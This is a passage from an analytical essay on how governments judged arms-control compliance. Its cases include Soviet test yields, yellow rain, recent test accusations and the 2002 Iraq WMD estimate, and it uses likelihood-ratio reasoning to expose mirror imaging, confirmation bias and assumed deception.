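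Even a perfect correction leaves random error. Analysts commonly described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 times out of 100, they would estimate a 150-kiloton test at between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests repeatedly at the limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. By the late 1980s, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. The American results helped estimate how often a country that believed itself compliant would appear to exceed the limit, which the accusers had neglected to do.

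In 1984 the administration conceded that the evidence was "ambiguous" and that the government had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion". It still called a number of Soviet tests "a likely violation of legal obligations", and it repeated the charge in 1985. In 1987 it said that the finding "stands" while a review of its methods continued.

Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, recalls that the agencies split three to three. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought a violation was probable, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie. Hafemeister believes the process was politicised to ease pressure to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal for a complete test ban. Michael Krepon's *Taking Aim at the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Arms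 Control Wonk, 2019) puts the CIA on the accusing side, though the two accounts may describe different years. Either way, readers of the published finding could not have known how closely the agencies were divided.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 broke the deadlock. The two governments agreed to explode one nuclear device at each side's test site while scientists from both countries measured the yield on site. The Americans used the CORRTEX method, lowering an electrical cable into a hole drilled parallel to the one that held the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable's electrical length shortened. The first explosion took place in Nevada in August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988).

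The experiment gave seismologists an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield they knew independently. They could then check the bias correction and apply it to older records, including those of the disputed tests, which the experiment had not measured. The correction the government had used in 1987 proved much too low, and the higher value proposed by Sykes and another geophysicist, Jack Evernden, proved sound. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, and in September the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty. Hafemeister thought the seismic evidence should have been enough without the experiment.

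American doubts about verification had also delayed an exchange of data that might have eased them. Under the treaty's original protocol, the two sides would have exchanged geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area once the treaty was ratified. Because the United States did not ratify it, the exchange did not happen until June 1988. The data would not have been decisive, since the protocol gave neither side a way to confirm the yields the other reported.

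### Yellow rain

From the late 1970s, refugees from Laos and Cambodia described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that sickened and killed people. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found trichothecene mycotoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government accused the Soviet Union of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention by supplying toxins for use as weapons.

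Scientists who examined the yellow spots under a microscope found that they were largely pollen. Officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added the pollen to help the toxin lodge in the lungs. Meselson and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The grains had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it, and they came from plants that grow in the region. Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate, producing showers of yellow spots like one that fell on members of the team in Thailand in 1984.

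The bees account for the spots but not for the toxins. Other laboratories could not repeat the original toxin result. British government chemists, for example, found no trichothecenes in the samples they tested. Natural mould or a laboratory error could explain the few positive samples. This does not rule out a chemical attack in Laos or Cambodia, and some of the refugees had certainly been ill. The charge that Soviet toxins caused the illness has therefore been neither substantiated nor refuted.

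The American government did not withdraw the accusation. Reagan's 1987 report said that several efforts over the past year to investigate continuing reports of attacks had produced "no positive results", and that there was therefore no basis for amending the earlier conclusion. The administration treated these results as irrelevant to the original charge. Failing to confirm an attack in 1986 does not show that none took place in 1981, but the charge rested partly on similar reports, and an assessor should trust the old reports less when many new ones lead nowhere.

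### Suspected tests since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations recorded a small tremor near the Russian test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where American intelligence had noticed activity. Some officials suspected a nuclear test. According to Krepon, the cause was a very small earthquake southeast of the site. It occurred under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres away. That location alone made a test unlikely, and the activity at the site was unrelated to the tremor.

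Two years later, American newspapers reported speculation in the intelligence agencies that Russia had secretly carried out a test on 8 September 1999. Spring, who opposed the treaty, took the agencies' inability to decide whether a test had happened as proof that nobody could verify compliance.

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the treaty's zero-yield standard, which rules out even the smallest nuclear explosion. He later said only that Russia had the capability to conduct such tests, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Blame Game on Nuclear Testing Risks Wider Dangers*. A White House official then asserted that Russia had acted contrary to its obligations. According to a senior intelligence official cited by *Time*, the agencies agreed that Russia was assembling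 the facilities to test but had no consensus that it had tested. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected no such test. Krepon suspected that the charge was based on new construction at the Russian site, and noted that the United States had also built new facilities at its own site for experiments that the treaty allows.

Asia Times reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of at least one "yield-producing" test in June 2020. He made the accusation the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired. He said China had muffled the test by decoupling, or exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. China called the accusation a false narrative. The monitoring organisation said its network had detected no explosion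 consistent with the claim.

The network's failure to detect a test is weak evidence against a small, well-muffled one, which it would probably have missed. It does count against a larger test. The six-year delay doesn't settle much either. Governments do hold back intelligence to protect its source or until publishing it suits them, although Asia Times found it hard to explain why Washington would have held back compelling evidence since 2020. The accusation remains unresolved. No state can demand an inspection because the treaty is not in force, and the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors would look for have since decayed.

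### How far to trust the record

Krepon used the history of refuted test charges to argue that the 2019 charge deserved suspicion. That history is relevant, but less so than the number of cases suggests. The 150-kiloton error came from a faulty conversion formula, which the joint experiment corrected. A charge based on photographs of tunnels or on intercepted messages would not repeat that error. The practice of presenting a disputed estimate to the public as the view of one government may carry over from the 1980s.

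Later evidence tested five of the charges in the table and confirmed two. That 40% rate would be a misleading prior for the next charge, because governments choose which suspicions to make public, sometimes for political reasons, and the record contains almost nothing about suspicions they weighed and dropped. Also, only some charges are ever tested. Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk ended in admissions because the Soviet system opened up and then collapsed, and American doubts about tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea ended because inspectors went in. Charges of tiny, muffled explosions can stay unresolved indefinitely, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence of how often states conduct them.

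The record also omits cheating that nobody noticed. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its shorter-range SS-23 missiles. Hafemeister recounts that the United States learned only in early 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some of these missiles, 72 in all, after East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on elimination. Whether or not that was right, American intelligence had missed the missiles, and they might never have entered the record if East Germany had kept quiet.

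The administration's confidence was also an unreliable guide to which accusations were true. In January 1984 it hedged on the yield limit, where it was wrong, and hedged less on Krasnoyarsk, where it was right. It did not hedge at all on biological weapons. One sentence of the fact sheet correctly accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, and also accused it of involvement in the use of toxins in Southeast Asia, which nobody has substantiated.

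Distrust of Soviet explanations led American officials to the right conclusion about the radar and the anthrax, but the wrong one about the test yields and the yellow rain. Moscow denied all four charges, so its denials did little to show which were true. The accusers' critics had a mixed record too. Meselson was right to doubt yellow rain, but in the 1980s he also found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax, as the Soviets said, and his own team's work later disproved this. In 2019 the American administration that made the doubtful testing charge also accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, and Krepon found the evidence for the missile charge compelling.

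The refuted and unsubstantiated charges are more useful for showing what the accusers overlooked. Scientists outside the intelligence agencies did much to identify the natural causes of the evidence, which were cold rock, bee droppings and a small earthquake. In each case, the officials who believed the charge had underestimated how likely the evidence was if the accused country was innocent. An assessor with a new suspicion can correct for this by asking specialists how often the relevant natural or industrial process produces such evidence, and by running the same test on a country known to comply.

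## How the 2002 Iraq assessment turned ambiguous signs into a firm charge

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, in defiance of United Nations resolutions. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the team they sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991, had probably destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War, and had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. The agencies were right about one violation, since Iraq was building missiles that could fly farther than the UN limit of 150 kilometres.

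US intelligence agencies presented their conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgement. They had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes until senators asked for it in September 2002, during a debate about military action, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. They had three weeks for work that usually takes several months. In the key judgements, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), they admitted, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." They blamed Iraqi concealment and said with "high confidence" that they were not detecting parts of the programmes.

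The Senate committee found that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The fullest public account of how the agencies went wrong is the 2005 *Case Study* on Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. The agencies obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs by spinning it as a gas at very high speed inside a rotating tube called a rotor. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes as casings for an 81-millimetre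 artillery rocket, the Nasser 81.

| Feature of the tubes | Fit with rockets | Fit with centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in the Nasser 81; at least 14 other countries used it in rockets | Usable, though Iraq's most advanced earlier prototype had carbon-fibre rotors |
| Diameter and wall thickness | Identical to the Nasser 81 | Too narrow and too thick, according to the Energy Department; close to two old designs, according to the CIA |
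| Precision | Seemingly excessive, but inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when copying a design | Less than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
| Number ordered | Large, as artillery rockets would require | Enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run |

A centrifuge made from these tubes would have done a quarter to a fifth of the work of Iraq's earlier prototype, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if better designs existed, and that old aluminium designs were the only ones it had built without much foreign help. This was a reasonable explanation of why Iraq might accept a poor centrifuge, but not of why the tubes matched an Iraqi rocket exactly.

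All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this consensus to policymakers. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it was making rockets, and the analysts responsible for estimating that got it wrong. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, called rocket use "highly unlikely". Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

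Analysts used contrary evidence to support the theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army centre called this a cover story. But if hearing that explanation makes an analyst more suspicious, not hearing it should, for consistency, make the analyst less suspicious. Guilty and innocent buyers would both have said the tubes were for rockets, so the statement should have changed the estimated probability of guilt very little.

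The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department and added that Iraq had made little effort to keep its purchases secret. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for rockets, though it was puzzled that Iraq had previously made do with less precise tubes and, just before the war, was accepting domestically made ones of lower quality. It attributed the strict specifications largely to engineers who feared their superiors and wanted to look effective, an innocent explanation that few outside Iraq could have guessed.

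### The uranium claim

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports of a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One purported to give the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons of yellowcake, or refined natural uranium. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean yellowcake and let the matter drop. Analysts could read Wilson's report as evidence for or against a deal.

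In the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, but they left the claim out of the key judgements. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious". Days later, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. The bureau soon questioned their authenticity, but the CIA did not examine them for months. President Bush cited a British version of the claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address. When the IAEA received the documents, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

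The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, though it did find a record of a 2001 offer of uranium from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraq appears to have turned down. Lord Butler's official 2004 review nevertheless called the British government's statement well-founded, because it drew on other intelligence and not on the forged documents. Whether Iraqi officials ever inquired about buying uranium in Africa therefore remains disputed, but there is no good evidence of a purchase.

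The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from the uranium reports, attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and signs that Iraq was reassembling its nuclear scientists. Each side thought the other's main evidence was weak. The WMD Commission pointed out that the phrase "most agencies" in the estimate hid this disagreement. Readers would naturally have taken the agreement of several agencies as added support for the conclusion, though the agencies did not agree on any sufficient reason for it.

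### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. The foreign service refused to let them question him but passed on its interview reports. The Defense Department's human intelligence service had circulated almost 100 of these reports by September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful. It saw itself as a mere "conduit" and left analysts to judge his credibility.

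American agencies had previously judged that Iraq *could* have biological weapons. In the 2002 estimate they said with "high confidence" that it *had* them, mainly because of Curveball. They cited three other sources for the mobile plants, but each had supplied only one report. The Defense Department had labelled one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, and analysts used it again. Another recanted after the war.

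There were also warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 an American official who met him reported that he seemed severely hungover. In 2001 the service handling him called him "out of control". In April 2002 a second foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of his account, but some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite photographs of the site where he said the trailers operated showed a wall across their route, but analysts supposed that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

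In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the intelligence service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked publicly. On 19 December, one of the division's officers argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on him. The agency's leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons answered that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and the analyst's view prevailed.

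Those arguments were weaker than they sounded. A trained chemical engineer could describe a workable plant whether or not it existed. The division's officer pointed out that the corroborated details showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that some of his knowledge might have come from published sources. A well-informed liar would have given the same details as an honest witness, so the likelihood ratio was close to one.

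On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the mobile plants to the UN Security Council. The division chief said he had warned CIA director George Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, about Curveball before the speech. Tenet and McLaughlin did not recall any such warning. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell.

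After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998 when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a plant. The CIA first questioned him directly in March 2004, when he could not explain the wall, and it withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had invented his story to win permanent asylum. The Survey Group judged that two trailers captured in Iraq had almost certainly been built to generate hydrogen.

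### The tanker trucks

Analysts relied mainly on satellite photographs of trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots to judge whether Iraq had chemical weapons. At about 11 sites they saw what they took to be signs of them. The most important was a distinctive "Samarra-type" tanker truck, which had regularly accompanied chemical munitions in the 1980s and during the Gulf War. They also noted unusual security and freshly graded soil, which might have hidden traces of a spill.

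Depots need tanker trucks to supply water and fight fires, and the munitions being moved might have been conventional. Analysts knew how often the trucks had accompanied chemical weapons, but they did not establish how often the trucks visited depots that had none. After the war the Survey Group closely inspected the two sites with the strongest signs and found no chemical munitions. The agency that analyses satellite images reassessed one of the sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

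Analysts also thought that the activity had increased from March 2002, and inferred that Iraq had recently restarted production. But the United States had expanded its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites that month. If a tanker visits a depot one day in five, twenty photographs will catch it about four times and fifty will catch it about ten times, although nothing at the depot has changed. Dividing sightings by photographs corrects for this only where earlier photographs exist, and satellites had not regularly photographed Al Musayyib before. The coverage had grown because a 2000 study had recommended paying more attention to suspected weapons sites, so suspicion of Iraq had helped to create the evidence that seemed to confirm it. Many of the analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed.

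Analysts also used informants' reports. One informant said that Iraq had built a castor oil factory that could produce the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, so analysts assumed he meant the factory could produce both. Another claimed that Iraq had a single weapon that was nuclear, biological and chemical at once. Analysts dismissed this as absurd but kept his report that Iraq had learned to stabilise the nerve agent VX. The absurd claim should have lowered their trust in everything he said.

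No agency recorded a dissent on chemical weapons in the key judgements. Two analysts at the Army centre later said they had thought the estimate of Iraq's stockpile was too high and that the official in charge had deliberately left out their view. The WMD Commission found that the centre had several chances to record a dissent through the Defense Intelligence Agency but did not take them.

### How uncertainty disappeared

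Analysts took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons. From the number of trucks, they inferred that Iraq had already supplied such weapons to its forces, and from that they concluded that it must have restarted production within the past year. The WMD Commission called this "layering", or building one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubt in the first. If each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An analyst who treats each "probably" as a fact before moving on will report the last step at 80%. Other evidence could still support the conclusion, but this chain alone would not justify that figure.

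Layering also inflated the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. In 1999 analysts put it at between 10 and 100 metric tons, largely because Iraq's declarations did not match what UN inspectors had found. In 2002 they said it was probably between 100 and 500 tons, so the earlier maximum became the new minimum. Claims about biological weapons also affected judgments about chemical ones. One senior analyst said that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way. Those reports were fabricated, and they raised confidence about chemical weapons without adding any evidence about them.

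More caveats disappeared as the findings moved from analysts to leaders. The agencies wrote twice in the estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before they admitted, on page 13, that they knew less about the programme than they had before the Gulf War. Analysts called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his claims were technically plausible, but a general reader would have thought they trusted him. In the president's daily brief, the titles were sometimes more alarming than the articles, and a series of articles based on one source looked like growing confirmation.

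The public saw an even firmer version. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the unclassified paper released that October, began "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction" programmes, while the secret estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" them. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words missing from the public paper. The change began as a clerical accident, not a decision to exaggerate. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, before a classified estimate existed, and officials drafted the two separately. When they later tried to reconcile them, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out. But the public paper also said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for rockets, and did not mention that these included the government's centrifuge experts.

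Analysts also did not say how they had approached the evidence. Some told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case reading because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That makes sense for a commander deciding whether soldiers need protective suits, because an unneeded suit does little harm. But readers of the estimate took the result as a judgement of what was probably true. In a paper on Iraq's possible links to al-Qaeda, the CIA had told readers that it had deliberately set out to look for connections. If analysts had explained their approach in the estimate too, they could have warned commanders about a danger without telling Congress that it was likely.

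### The lesson of 1991

American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued several methods of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than they had thought. In 1995 they learned that they had also badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. By 2002 analysts feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

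Analysts were right to raise the prior probability that Iraq was hiding something, and to put less weight on failing to find it. But they gave that failure no weight at all. In one CIA memorandum, analysts took years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the mobile plants were "well hidden". Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss them as sources of disinformation. In effect, analysts demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable informant could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

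Butler found a similar problem in Britain, where he thought analysts had tended to overreact to past errors. This created a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the accepted view. The American agencies could have asked which signs they had overlooked before 1991 and whether similar signs were present in 2002, instead of assuming concealment.

### The dispute over political pressure

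The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. Its staff questioned the analysts, who all denied it. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation investigated separately and agreed, although he thought that the analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure to produce reports than any others in the agency's history. The Senate committee's 2004 report also found no evidence that officials had coerced analysts. None of these inquiries set out to establish how leaders had used the intelligence. The Senate committee did so in a 2008 report, which found that leaders' statements about the nuclear programme broadly reflected the intelligence but left out the agencies' substantial disagreements.

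Critics thought this test was too narrow. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia at the time, made a fuller case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. He wrote that asking analysts whether anyone had openly pressured them would reveal only the crudest influence, because analysts knew which conclusions the administration wanted and could favour them without noticing. In his view, the government had largely decided on war already and used intelligence to justify the decision.

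Some testimony to the WMD Commission supports Pillar. The intelligence officer for the region, the post Pillar held, described a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraqi weapons, though he said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. CIA weapons analysts said their managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus.

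Political influence explains the timing less well. Analysts began to raise their estimates of Iraqi biological weapons in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA adopted its view of the tubes before the September 2001 attacks. Foreign intelligence services whose governments had less interest in war also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the services shared reports without naming the sources and could mistake one informant for several.

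On the available evidence, politics probably did not create the central beliefs, which were several years old, but it made them harder to question in 2002. It may also have distorted the evidence without anyone changing a judgement. When one senior official kept asking about a topic, analysts answered each question with a new briefing paper. Other officials could take the number of papers as a sign of the topic's importance, though the extra papers, like the extra satellite photographs, partly reflected how closely Washington was looking.

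### Wrong but not unreasonable

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), that the agencies' main conclusion was wrong but not unreasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programmes and obstructed inspectors, so it seemed more plausible that it was hiding something than that it had secretly disarmed while behaving as if it had not. Jervis argued that better methods would mainly have made analysts less confident, and would probably not have led them to the truth.

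The WMD Commission largely agreed, calling the belief that Iraq had kept some ability to make chemical weapons the only sensible conclusion "in many ways". It criticized the agencies because in 12 years they never wrote an analysis of the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons, but it doubted that doing so would have led them to the right answer. Even some Iraqi generals believed their country had such weapons.

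Jervis's argument is strongest for chemical and biological weapons and weaker for the nuclear programme, where the critical question was technical and the agencies could have answered it at the time. The Energy Department identified the purpose of the tubes correctly. The State Department's bureau went further and called the evidence "inadequate" to support the judgement that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. But even the bureau thought that Iraq was making at least a limited effort, which was more than the Survey Group later found.

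If the agencies had expressed less confidence, the United States might still have gone to war. Pillar thought the decision did not depend on the estimate, and some officials were willing to act on a small probability. But members of Congress, who voted that October to authorise force, would have known that the case for a nuclear programme depended mainly on tubes that the government's own centrifuge experts thought were for rockets.

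## Correcting for mirror imaging, confirmation bias and the assumption of deception

Analysts sometimes choose worst-case reading deliberately, but they also slip into it through habits they do not notice. Mirror imaging is assuming that the other side reasons and behaves as one's own side would. Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing and trusting evidence that fits what one already believes. The assumption of deception is treating missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. All three distort the likelihood ratio, usually because the analyst misjudges what an innocent state would do.

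### Mirror imaging

An analyst explaining another government's behaviour can ask what those particular people are likely to be thinking, or ask, "Why would I do that?" The second question is easier because it requires no knowledge of the other country. Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who had led an outside review of American intelligence ten years earlier, calls asking it mirror imaging in *Team B* (1986) and considers it the opposite of scientific method.

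In treaty disputes, mirror imaging often takes the form "we would hide something only if we were guilty". Suppose analysts from a fairly open country think that a cheating state would hide a suspicious site 90% of the time and a compliant state only 2% of the time. Hiding the site then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which raises a 10% prior probability of cheating to 83%. If the accused state is so secretive that it hides 60% of its lawful military sites, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 14%.

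The Soviet Union held that verification should not infringe a state's right to keep military secrets or gather more information than a treaty required. According to *Technology and politics*, it began encrypting its missile telemetry after learning through espionage how well American satellites could intercept signals. It therefore had a reason to encrypt whether or not it was cheating.

Mirror imaging can also make analysts too trusting, if they assume that a treaty partner would find cheating as pointless as they would, so correcting for it may raise suspicion. In written assessments, it usually shows up as a phrase such as "no legitimate reason to", with no evidence of what the other government regards as a reason. Analysts can test such a claim by counting how often that government hides sites that everyone agrees are lawful.

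### Confirmation bias

A rocket factory suspected of making forbidden missiles has a high fence, armed guards, a night shift, a rail link and engineers trained abroad. Factories that make only permitted rockets have these features just as often, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a 10% prior should stay at 10%. An analyst who already believes the factory is violating the treaty may count each one as slight support, with a ratio of 1.5. Five such ratios multiply to 7.6, which raises the probability from 10% to 46%.

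In a written assessment, confirmation bias looks like a list of observations "consistent with" a violation. Each statement may be true, but the list doesn't help judge whether a violation occurred until the analyst adds how consistent the same observations are with compliance.

Weak evidence adds up when each piece is more likely if the state is guilty than if it is innocent, and the pieces are independent. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the report of Pipes's Team B, complained that intelligence estimates dismissed Soviet weapons programmes one at a time and missed their combined effect. The objection is sound if the likelihood ratio for each programme really is 1.5.

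### The assumption of deception

Let *g* be the probability that a search finds signs of a violation if the state is cheating, and *i* the probability that it finds such signs, mistakenly, if the state is complying. A find is evidence of cheating only if *g* is greater than *i*. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is:

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *i*)

Let *g* be the probability that a search finds suspicious evidence if the state is cheating, and *i* the probability that it does so if the state is complying. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then (1 − *g*)/(1 − *i*). When *g* is greater than *i*, this ratio is less than 1, so a fruitless search must lower suspicion, if only slightly. An analyst who assumes deception gives a find a ratio above 1 and finding nothing a ratio of 1 or more, which no probabilities allow. That analyst's suspicion can rise but never fall, so the search doesn't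 test it.

People make this mistake because part of the reasoning is correct. In the factory example, the prior probability of cheating is 10%, and we can assume that a cheat is equally likely to be careless or careful. Analysts search satellite images for a warhead store, which a factory making only space rockets would not need. They would find a careless cheat's store 90% of the time and a careful cheat's 10% of the time, and would mistake a harmless building for a store 5% of the time.

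| | Before the search | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | 90% | 94.5% |
| Cheating carelessly | 5% | 0.5% |
| Cheating carefully | 5% | 5% |

If the state is cheating, there is now a 90% chance that it is hiding the store well, up from 50%. But the probability that it is cheating has fallen from 10% to 5.5%. An analyst can easily mistake "if there is a store, it is well hidden" for "there is a well-hidden store". A second fruitless search of the same kind lowers the probability of cheating only to 4.8%, because it mostly misses the same careful cheats. Lowering it much further would take a different kind of search.

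Suspecting concealment is sometimes correct. If a search could not have detected a violation, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the analyst's estimate. Direct signs of hiding, such as decoys or forged records, count against a state if compliant states produce them less often than violators do. Missing evidence can also point to guilt when an innocent state would have left traces. For example, a supposed space-rocket factory that never sends a rocket to a launch site deserves more suspicion, provided that seeing deliveries would have reassured the analyst. Analysts can guard against wrongly assuming deception by writing down, before the search, which results would lower their estimate.

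### Team B and the missing submarine detector

In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts challenge the annual intelligence estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. A presidential advisory board had pressed for this because it thought the estimates were too mild. Two groups examined air defences and missile accuracy, and a third, led by Pipes and now usually called Team B, examined Soviet objectives.

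Team B's other members were the strategist William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation and two retired generals, John Vogt and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. An advisory panel included the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and a young official named Paul Wolfowitz. Pipes chose the members, with the CIA director's approval. According to the report, they were deliberately chosen from among analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. They had twelve weeks to see whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates indicated.

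Team B argued that mirror imaging was perhaps the gravest flaw in the estimates. American analysts saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet leaders did too, although Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win one.

Team B's own reasoning was weakest on submarines. The United States relied on missile submarines that the Soviet Union could not find. The estimates described a vigorous Soviet research effort with little chance of success within ten years. Some of the research was on detecting submarines without listening for them, such as by their magnetism or wakes. Team B wrote that, given the money spent, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

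Suppose American intelligence would have missed such a system 60% of the time. Seeing none is then 0.6 times as likely if the system exists as if it doesn't, which lowers a 20% suspicion to 13%. The absence was puzzling only to someone who assumed that heavy spending produces working equipment, and it was a reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers often spend heavily on a hard problem and fail.

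Team B had a better argument for uncertainty. The estimates included a firm ten-year forecast despite stating that the United States knew little about the Soviet research. The team asked for a neutral scientific review and insisted that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. Both positions were reasonable, but neither was evidence that a system was already at sea.

Nothing made public since has shown that the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines in the open ocean. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it built about half that many. Team B itself used mirror imaging when it assessed the Backfire. It conceded that Soviet training and the shortage of refuelling aircraft pointed to targets in Europe and China. But it argued that the bomber's range did not rule out attacks on the United States, partly because American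 planners intended to refuel their own shorter-range FB-111 to strike the Soviet Union.

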